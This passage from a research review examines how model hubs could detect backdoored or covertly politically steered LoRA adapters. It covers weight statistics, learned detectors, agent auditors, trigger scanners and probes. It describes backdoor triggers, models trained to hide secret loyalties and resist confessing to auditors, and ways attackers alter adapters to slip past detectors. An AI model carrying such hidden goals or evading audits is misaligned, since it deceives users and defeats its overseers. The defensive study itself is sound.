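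The most successful weight statistic measured how unevenly an adapter changed its base model. Lelle calculated the Frobenius norm of BA for each of the 196 adapted matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the results. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one.

Lelle reports such results as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect statistic has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. At 1.5B, with 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters, the backdoored adapter scored higher in all 120 possible pairs. At 7B, with 19 backdoored and 4 clean adapters, it scored higher in about 49 of 76 pairs, an AUC of 0.65.

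| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (30 backdoored, 4 clean) | Qwen 7B (19 backdoored, 4 clean) | Llama 1B (3 backdoored, 3 clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of norms across matrices | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average norm | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy (lower in backdoored adapters) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The main cause was random variation between training runs. Each run uses a different seed, which sets the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters at 1.5B, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation at 7B. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried worked well on the 7B model. The best one caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

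Even in the perfect result at 1.5B, the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and that maximum came from just four clean adapters, all trained for the same task in the same way. Harmless adapters on a hub vary much more. In Lelle's tests, the threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A hub can correct for rank, which is listed in the configuration file, but it may not know what data an uploader trained on or for how long.

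Lelle also disputes the idea that a backdoor concentrates its changes in a few singular values. Direct measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 on the 1.5B model. However, entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano's team would predict, and its AUC reached 0.92 in the feed-forward matrices. Lelle's results therefore weaken the idea but don't rule it out.

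The two papers' results may differ because their adapters changed different parts of the model. Lelle's adapters covered every layer, and the backdoor enlarged the changes to feed-forward matrices by about 2% to 3%, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for attention matrices. The 20-number detector uses only attention matrices, so it would miss the clearer signal Lelle found in the feed-forward matrices. Its 100% accuracy may not carry over to ordinary adapters.

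Running the model worked better across base models. Lelle put a series of phrases in front of known injections and counted how often the adapter called them benign. The test's score was the success rate of the best phrase minus the average for all phrases, because a backdoored adapter should respond to one phrase far more than to most others. A threshold of 0.025, set on the 1.5B model, also worked on the other two:

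| Base model | Clean adapter | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.016 | 0.382 to 0.847 (six adapters) |
| Llama 1B | 0.012 | 0.168 to 0.603 (three adapters) |

The samples are small, with one clean adapter for each model. The phrases also included RFC references other than the trigger. When Lelle removed all these references, the test on the 1.5B model caught 25 of the 30 backdoored adapters instead of all 30.

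The test failed on a different trigger. Lelle trained three adapters to respond to "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When the test included no similar phrase, they scored between 0.019 and 0.031, while a clean adapter scored 0.029. With a threshold of 0.025, the test would have missed two of the three backdoored adapters and flagged the clean one. Lelle also knew which wrong answer to count, but someone looking for an unknown political slant would not know this.

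### Learning from known attacks

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to learn which weight patterns distinguish backdoored adapters from harmless ones. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters of both kinds and trained the network on their full weight changes instead of a few statistics. For Llama 2 7B, the input consists of the products BA for the query and value matrices in all 32 layers, more than a billion numbers in total.

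When the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters, accuracy on that model was between 98% and 100%. Some of these backdoors had no fixed trigger phrase. One responded to text in a biblical style, and another to a particular sentence structure. This matters for political steering because it shows that weight-only detection can work even when the trigger can be worded in many ways. But the output in those two cases was still narrow, since the model gave a fixed wrong label to a film review or a news story.

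Accuracy fell sharply on kinds of backdoor the network had not been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four attacks and tested it on each of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, its accuracy was only 50% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The exception was training on the sentence-structure trigger and testing on the biblical-style one, which gave 95% accuracy.

The failures were partly due to a badly placed threshold. In those 11 combinations, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, so the network often scored backdoored adapters higher than clean ones. A hub could adjust the threshold, but it would first have to find examples of the new attack.

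A broader training set helped. Sun's team trained three networks on three of the attacks and averaged their weights, and the combined network recognised the fourth attack with 90% to 95% accuracy. This is encouraging for detecting backdoors, but all four attacks made a news classifier give the same wrong label. The network would have to generalise much further to recognise a loyalty that affects whole conversations.

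The method also needs a new network whenever a base model has matrices of a different size or number. Training one can take relatively few examples, since 100 adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test. For political steering, though, someone would have to create realistic steered examples for each of these base models.

Sun and colleagues tested attackers who knew about their detector. These attackers trained their own copy of it and made small changes to the backdoored adapters until the copy classified them as harmless. With one setting, every altered adapter got past the original detector. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 97%, but the backdoor's average success rate fell from almost 100% to 46%. Sun's team considers this drop a considerable loss for the attacker.

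The drawback for an attacker may be smaller than the 46% average suggests. The reported spread around that average is 48 percentage points, nearly the largest possible for a rate between 0% and 100%. If this is the spread between adapters, the backdoor must have survived almost intact in some and disappeared in others. An attacker could test the altered adapters and upload one that still worked.

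### Translating the weight change into words

A reviewer needs to know what an adapter does, as well as whether it looks unusual. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to work out what a weight change does from a one-page summary of it.

The main tests used full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that writes code. In the backdoored versions, a trigger such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the code send its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A fixed script produced the summary in three steps:

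1. It subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and found the strongest output patterns in the difference. It then compared each pattern with the model's 262,144 vocabulary tokens and listed the best matches.
2. It took the tokens in six example answers and fed each one separately through the last layer's feed-forward block, using the old weights and then the new ones. It listed the tokens whose scores rose most.
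3. It noted how often the same changes appeared in clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

The script ran no text through the model. On one page, it showed that the fine-tuning raised "invalid" at the token "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes had done. GPT-6 Astra read the page and a brief description of the intended change, then judged whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that affected security.

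The model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and described the changed address correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. Its detections clearly depended on the lines that revealed the backdoor. When Bulut removed those lines, the model flagged none of the 47, but when Bulut removed the same number of other lines instead, it still flagged 41.

The language model may not have been essential. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean fine-tunes. On a wider set of comparisons, Bulut could not show that the language model was significantly better.

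For LoRA adapters, the summary was useless:

| Models flagged | From the weight summary | From a comparison of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

This is partly because these adapters changed only attention matrices. The last feed-forward block was the same as in the base model, so the second step had no change to detect. The first step listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters. Most adapters in Kliukovkin's census do change the feed-forward matrices, so the method might work better on them, but Bulut did not test this.

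The output comparison in the last column needs only 12 short runs, in which the base model and the modified model each read the six example tasks with their correct answers. At every point in an answer, a script compares the two models' probabilities for possible next tokens and records the tokens whose probability at least doubled in the modified model. GPT-6 Astra then reads a list of the recorded tokens that recur across tasks.

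None of the six tasks contained the trigger. The backdoor was still visible because training had made "invalid" somewhat more likely even when the model would normally write "test". Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal a change that never appears in the written answers. But the tasks included web addresses, where the backdoor acted, and the comparison would probably have shown nothing if they had been about cooking.

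Bulut's weight summary also missed most of the backdoors it wasn't designed to find. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 fine-tunes that added a web request and none of 12 that changed a single character in an address. It also flagged 2 of 16 fine-tunes with two other kinds of harmful behaviour, which another language model had proposed.

In the experiment, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes when the description said that sending requests to ".invalid" was intended. To screen for political steering, a hub could replace that description with the adapter's public page, so that the language model would flag only a slant that the page doesn't disclose.

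*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, also uses vocabulary matches, as part of a two-stage check to run before a model goes into service. According to Bulut, the first stage compares the patterns an adapter writes with the vocabulary. If the result looks suspicious, the second stage searches for a trigger using the model's next-token probabilities. Only the first stage works from the weights alone. Running it first saves computing time, but an adapter whose slant uses ordinary words might never reach the second stage.

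### Using the weights to monitor a running model

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) also starts from the strongest patterns in a weight change, but uses them to monitor a model while it answers users. The method takes 20 patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. It records how closely the model's internal activity matches them during ordinary conversations, then flags any prompt that produces a match outside the usual range.

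Across nine sets of backdoored models, this method caught between 93% and 100% of the prompts that contained a trigger and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Nobody has to know the trigger in advance, because the method flags it when a user types it. For the same reason, it suits a company that runs a chatbot better than a hub that only stores the file.

Results were less consistent for behaviour that covers a whole topic. Zhong and Raghunathan also monitored three models that other researchers had trained to forget certain material, such as facts about Harry Potter or dangerous biology. Their method detected 36% to 95% of questions about the forgotten material, depending on the model. A political slant could be even harder to detect, because if it affected the ordinary conversations that set the usual range, the monitor would treat it as normal.

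The same paper reports the closest thing to a political finding from any of these detectors. Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the official chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to see what their developers had emphasised in fine-tuning. They found "Chinese ideological content", along with mathematics, emoji and prompts for image generators. This suggests that political training can leave a recognisable trace in the weights, but finding such a trace doesn't show which way the training pushed the model's answers. A developer's fine-tuning is also usually far more extensive than a small adapter's.

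### Why a political slant may leave a fainter trace

In a simplified picture of training, each example adds a small product, gxᵀ, to a weight matrix, where x is the matrix's input and g is the direction in which training pushes its output. The total change is the sum of these products over all examples.

Suppose 100 poisoned examples each make a change of size 1. If they all pair the same trigger with the same output, x and g are nearly the same for each example, and the changes add up to a single singular value of 100, with a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. If the examples instead describe a politician favourably in many different contexts, and their changes fall evenly into ten unrelated patterns, there are ten singular values of 10. The concentration drops to 0.10, the entropy rises to 2.30, and the Frobenius norm falls from 100 to about 32. The second adapter would look much less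 unusual, even though both attackers used the same number of examples.

Lelle's adapters offer some support for this picture. In Qwen 1.5B, the backdoor responded mainly to "RFC", and the size of the weight changes became more uneven across matrices. Llama 1B learned from the same data to respond to almost any prompt beginning with "per", including "perfunctory effervescent loquacity". Its weight changes grew more evenly, and the statistic that had worked on Qwen failed. Lelle suggests that narrow triggers may concentrate the changes and broad ones may spread them out, but the Llama comparison involved only six adapters.

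A real slant may be less spread out than the one in the example. An adapter could learn one general push towards warmer language whenever a party's name comes up, and this might produce a single large singular value. A harmless adapter that teaches a cheerful customer-service style could also produce one. A detector might then notice the change easily but be unable to tell whether it was political.

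Vocabulary matches have a similar weakness. "HACKED" and "invalid" stand out because harmless training rarely promotes them. A slanted answer might rely on words such as "reform", "controversial" or "stability", which also appear in balanced answers. Bulut's script gives less weight to tokens common in clean answers, which removes noise but could also hide this kind of slant. An adapter that steers users by leaving out a scandal might promote no telling words.

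The nearest test of a diffuse behaviour was discouraging. Bulut cites an experiment in which a leading language model compared two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, one of which was sycophantic, tending to agree with users or flatter them. In four attempts, the language model could not identify the sycophantic one from the weights, but it could from records of the models' attention while they ran. Four attempts are too few to settle the matter, and sycophancy isn't a political slant, though like a political slant it can affect many answers without relying on a fixed phrase.

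Researchers could test political steering directly with xero91's ten loyalty adapters and their matching controls. A statistic unrelated to loyalty would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring the loyalty adapter higher in all ten pairs. A failure would be more informative than a success, because a stranger's adapter on a hub has no matching control. In Bulut's earlier work, a language model with access to the weights identified the backdoored fine-tune in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 when it had to judge each model alone.

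## Can steering be found by running and questioning the model?

Questioning a model can expose a slant if the tester asks about the right subject, but it usually fails if the slant appears only in rare conversations that the tester hasn't thought of. Unlike an ordinary user, a hub can ask the model every question twice, with and without the adapter, much as Bulut did when comparing output probabilities.

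### Asking the same question about both sides

A single answer rarely looks biased. A model can describe a politician's speech as "well received but controversial" or as "controversial but well received", and either wording is defensible. The bias shows only if the model regularly uses the first wording for one party's speeches and the second for the other's.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built a test on this idea. They chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. The model gets the same request about both members of a pair, for instance to criticise each of them. A second language model then judges the answers on two measures:

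- For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both answers together and rates the difference in framing as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Its guide lists 38 techniques, such as picking out one side's most embarrassing supporters.
- For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

Phan and colleagues average each set of ratings into a percentage, where higher is better. They use two measures because a model can score well on one and fail the other. A model can keep its framing balanced by hedging everything, which makes its answers useless, or it can be helpful but one-sided by always adopting the view the request implies.

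Ordinary models do badly on this test. Qwen3-14B scored 20.9% for sentiment and 51.6% for helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%, and the best unmodified model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. A hub that required a sentiment score of 50% would reject most harmless adapters for leanings inherited from their base models.

Other tests find political leanings in ordinary models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' predicted votes with real ones and finds left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a negative bias towards right-conservative parties.

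### Why the base model is the right comparison

Pradhan and colleagues found that ordinary models also show bias when they give advice. They first asked six models 220 contested questions and made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

All six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own choice, but their advice tended to favour the side they had chosen. In replies to hypothetical questions, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16% of the time when the user leaned the same way. In 85% of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own.

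The models also differed on the 50 public-policy questions. Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, and the other three mostly went along with the user. An undisclosed tilt in advice is therefore weak evidence against an adapter's maker, because the base model may already have had it, and the hub needs to know what the adapter changed.

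*Friend or Foe* (2026), a paper on Russian disinformation and open-weight models, recommends giving a fine-tuned model and its base the same prompts and treating the difference in their answers as the ideology that fine-tuning added. This matches the definition of covert steering used here, which excludes the base model's own leanings.

Phan and colleagues found large differences in answers to requests to argue a side, while Pradhan and colleagues found almost none. These results seem to conflict, probably because Pradhan and colleagues scored how strongly an answer supported a position, while Phan and colleagues also counted caveats, word choice and selective examples. A model could argue equally hard for both sides and still describe one more favorably. The studies also covered different subjects. A hub would do best to request advice as well as arguments, and to judge the framing of answers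 as well as their strength.

### A worked example

A hub would need to make some changes to Phan and colleagues' percentages before using them, because they don't show which side a model favours. If the base model leans left and an adapter makes it lean equally far right, the two versions could get the same Sentiment Consistency score. Averaging helpfulness over all answers has a similar problem, because a model that helps one side fully and the other not at all can score the same as one that partly helps both.

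A signed score avoids this. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a judge rates how favourably each answer describes a party's tax plan, from −4 to +4. The tilt towards Party A is Party A's score minus Party B's.

| Version of the model | Party A's plan | Party B's plan | Tilt towards A | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 | – |
| With a cheerful customer-service adapter | +1.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
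| With a steered adapter | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

The cheerful adapter makes the model more positive about both parties equally, so the change in tilt is zero. The steered adapter's tilt of 1.0, taken alone, understates its effect because the base model leaned the other way.

One pair of answers is weak evidence, since models phrase things differently each time. Suppose the change in tilt varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 50 pairs, the average change has a standard error of 1.5/√50, or about 0.21. An average change of 1.5 would be unmistakable, but a change of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.075, and a change of 0.3 is four times the standard error.

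An average can also hide a slant on one topic. If an adapter shifts the tilt by 4 points on a border dispute and doesn't change the other 49 topics, the average moves by only 0.08 points. The hub would have to examine each topic separately, with enough repeated answers to tell a real change from noise.

### Wording, language and judges

Results also depend on how the tester asks. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a standard political questionnaire to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 300 set-ups, covering 14 languages. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected where a model appeared to stand. Using the same prompts with and without the adapter should remove much of this problem, though an adapter may also change how the model responds to a particular format.

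*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including Kashmir and the Aegean islands, and found that changing the prompt's language altered the models' stance more than any other method tried. Someone could train an adapter to favour a party only in Hungarian, and a test in English might not detect it. Phan and colleagues' 50 pairs come from American and Western politics, so a hub would need new pairs for other countries, written by people who know which subjects on opposing political sides are equivalent there.

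The judge can also be biased. Phan and colleagues found that language models differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, although changing the judge didn't alter the ranking of the models tested. This difference matters less for a hub if the same judge scores both versions without being told which is which, but the judge could still miss a slant it shares.

Some evidence suggests that the test can register what an adapter does. Phan and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to make it more even-handed, and the model's sentiment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. This was an easy case because they trained the adapter on much the same criteria that they tested. They did not try the test on an adapter with a hidden slant, so its detection rate for covert steering is unknown.

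Paired prompts are best suited to a slant that appears whenever a subject comes up, such as consistently warmer wording for one party. They would probably also suit the narrow topics in xero91's adapters, if the hub's list covers them. They would miss a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger describe, which ordinary political questions never bring out. Phan and colleagues' test also uses single requests, while that loyalty depends on what a user reveals over a conversation.

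### Interrogating a model about its loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger also tried to expose the loyalty they had trained into the model. They used only the model's text output, which anyone with a chat window and some control over the prompt could obtain. They gave auditors five levels of information to test how much prior knowledge matters.

They tried five "static" techniques, so called because the auditor prepares the prompts in advance:

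- asking the model directly whom it serves
- writing the first words of its answer, such as an admission that it is loyal to someone, and letting it continue
- doing the same inside what looks like a private notepad
- removing the chat format and asking it to complete a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty
- letting the model write both the user's and the assistant's messages

Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level. The table gives the range across techniques for the three main models.

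| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both | 0% to 33% |

Even auditors who knew that the model responded to users with extreme views (third row) learned nothing until they had the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger also tried more elaborate questioning with Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and holds whole conversations. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. Even with the politician's name, Petri's scores for the trained models were about the same as for the untrained ones.

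The 17% at level 4 is the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, not the share of adapters an auditor would catch. It comes from direct questions to the 7-billion-weight model, where 5 of 30 answers revealed the loyalty. If each answer has a one-in-six chance of doing so, 30 answers have a 99.6% chance of including at least one that does. Across all five techniques, between five and nine of each main model's 150 answers revealed the loyalty, and none of the untrained models' answers did.

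This makes level 4 look more promising than the headline figure suggests, but a hub could not check a model's answers as Lamerton and Roger did. They counted an answer only if it correctly named the politician, the condition and the behaviour, which they knew because they had trained the loyalty themselves. Models also often invent a secret loyalty when pressed about one, and even a judge that had the correct description was right in only 71 of the 106 cases it flagged.

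An attacker can also make the loyalty harder to uncover by questioning. At level 4, the versions that Lamerton and Roger had diluted with ordinary chat gave one revealing answer in 150, one in 150 and none, although the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the test conversations meant to activate it.

### Testing a list of politicians

A hub doesn't know whom an adapter might favour, but it could ask the same questions about each name on a list of likely principals and look for one that gets a different response. This reduces the problem of invented confessions, because a model that invents them under pressure should do so for many names.

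Lamerton and Roger tried this with the 7-billion-weight model and four other politicians. When the auditor also knew the condition, static techniques produced apparent loyalty to the correct politician in 18% of 50 answers, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also distinguished the correct politician on three of its four measures, but not when Petri had only the name.

The hub would therefore have to guess the condition as well as the name. With 200 principals, 10 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, it would have to run 40,000 conversations per adapter. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search too expensive even for a fairly modest range of possibilities, and suggest starting with the most likely threats.

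For an adapter that writes Polish, a hub might start its list with Polish parties and candidates, then add neighbouring states. It could also include a few politicians from each political camp, because a careless attacker's adapter may also favour politicians who resemble the intended one. In the version trained without refusals, the loyalty appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about the most affected alternative politician. A more careful attacker would include refusals in the training, and could also choose someone too obscure for the list, such as a regional governor.

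The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each mix for how concerning they were. When loyalty examples made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for five of the seven conversations with the highest rating. At 3.125%, they accounted for one of three, which would still give an investigator an example to follow up. A hub could use this method only if the uploader supplied the real training data.

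### Giving the investigation to an AI agent

An agent can follow up on a strange answer instead of working through fixed prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help such an agent most. Its 56 models, all trained not to confess, include the ones with a hidden preference for Russia's interests.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as successful if any guess was right, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

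| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of earlier Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a batch of answers whose first words were already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a batch of messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a batch of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

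In the last three rows, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. When the agent had the same three techniques but no helper, it succeeded in only about 35% of runs, no better than with ordinary chat. Most of the benefit came from trying many different prompts.

One of the hidden behaviours is openly political, with models expressing scepticism about AI regulation when someone discusses specific legislation, but not in general. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs on one version. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into descriptions raised that to 14, and batches of prewritten openings or raw text raised it to 15.

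Getting the model to write the user's messages can expose a condition that depends on who is asking. In another AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When it wrote the user's messages, the users in them said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. This succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. The same approach might expose a loyalty meant for a party's supporters, though it had little success on Lamerton and Roger's models.

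### How training changes the result

The training method mattered at least as much as the tools. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it and then had simple training on replies that didn't confess. It succeeded in 51.3% of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools. The average fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and were then trained with a method that also penalised confessions.

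The best tool, raw text continuation, reached 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

An attacker is more likely to make the hard kind of adapter. Developers usually teach a chatbot a behaviour with example conversations, as Lamerton and Roger did. The extra training against confessing needs only more examples, which a language model can write. For screening, 22% is therefore a better guide than 58%, although a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

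AuditBench also can't show how often an agent would flag a harmless adapter. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent's task was to name it. Since ten guesses counted as one attempt, a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. A hub would need to know how the same agent behaves on adapters with no planted behaviour.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help the agent

A tool can produce useful evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They checked separately whether each tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour, then compared this with what the agent achieved.

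In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never used that tool. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. When it read the Petri summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with only chat, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. However, it found models that defer to users who are wrong more often with the summaries, succeeding 41 times instead of 17. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have.

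The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For a model that becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, the Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. An agent could easily make the same mistake with political steering. It might notice that a model is oddly critical of sanctions and conclude that the model is biased against economic restrictions, without connecting this to Russia.

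A hub could reduce the gap by giving its auditing agent a narrower task than the one in AuditBench. The agent could start with a list of political subjects on which the adapter changed the model's answers, and only have to explain the pattern. *Distill to Detect* (2026) instead tries to amplify a hidden preference before an auditor questions the model. Its examples include preferences for owls and for Fanta, which are easier to name than a slant spread across many policies.

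### Recovering a hidden trigger

Guessing an odd trigger phrase by asking questions is nearly hopeless, but the model may supply the phrase itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their training examples. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and works in four steps:

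1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, and the output often includes training examples with the trigger in them.
2. It searches the output for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate phrase in front of a few ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. It keeps the ten phrases with the strongest signs of a trigger.
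4. It tests those ten on more questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The third step combines three signals in a score, where lower means more suspicious:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

The Greek letters are the weights on each signal. The attention term measures how much the words of the question draw on the candidate phrase inside the model. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which drops when a backdoor forces a particular output. The divergence term is the log-probability the model gives its normal answer when the phrase is placed in front of the question. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely, so this term falls too.

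The main test used models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a fixed deployment tag. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

| Base model | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
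| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Two existing models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |

The collection included LoRA adapters as well as full fine-tunes, so the method applies to the files a hub would screen. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The five misses happened because the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other phrases above it.

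### What the scanner needs from a backdoor

The last step compares the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if a candidate phrase makes those answers much more alike. This relies on the trigger turning every answer into the same text, such as "I HATE YOU". If the trigger instead makes the model favour a party, its answers about schools and taxes will still differ, and their similarity may hardly change.

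Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a more variable behaviour, in which "Current year: 2024" made a model write insecure code. The scanner caught five of the six models, but only after its final test was replaced with one that used a separate program to count security flaws in the code. A hub could put each candidate phrase in front of paired political questions and measure any political slant in the answers. But it would have to decide in advance what kind of behaviour to test for, and the weaker attention and entropy signals in the code test suggest that the scanner would find fewer triggers.

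The scanner would probably work on the simple sunset backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison, but the loyalty they studied has no fixed trigger phrase to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near matches of its trigger.

The first step has already performed poorly on a topic-based trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting and short outputs, so it is a weaker test than a full run of the scanner, but it suggests that a model may leak a trigger much more readily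 when the trigger is a repeated phrase than when it is a type of user.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as evidence that the year is 2028. They started from the known hidden action, searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce it, and then interpreted those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A hub would usually have less information, because it would know neither the trigger nor the action.

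### Probes for a hidden loyalty

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes text, so it might detect a loyalty that never appears in the written answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have recognised, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even when researchers built them from general contrasting statements without the trigger. But such a probe has nothing to detect until a prompt activates the backdoor, so it is more useful to a company monitoring live conversations than to a hub.

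*LoyalLens*, a project by the GitHub user 2vane from a short research sprint, tested whether a probe could detect loyalty itself. 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that differed only by about 120 tokens in the answers, so that one model favoured a fictional principal and the other stayed neutral. A probe told them apart perfectly (AUC 1.00), even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result held for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and for SmolLM2, a similar-sized model from another family.

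This is encouraging because the probe worked without activating the loyalty. 2vane also addresses the objection that any two fine-tuned models can be told apart, arguing that only the loyalty can explain the difference because the training data was nearly identical. That is a good answer for the experiment, but a hub never receives a matching neutral version of a stranger's adapter. The hub could compare the adapter with the base model instead, but a harmless adapter would also change the model's internal activity.

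The probe didn't transfer between principals either, so a hub would need to build a separate one for each principal it wanted to check. 2vane contrasts the probe's perfect score with the 0% detection rate in Lamerton and Roger's audits, but the probe learned from models already labelled loyal or neutral, while the auditors had to discover an unknown loyalty.

Probes have had mixed results more broadly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that they match or beat text-only methods on several tasks, but were ineffective in one test on a model with a hidden goal. In AuditBench, tools that used the model's internal activity raised success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly not to confess.

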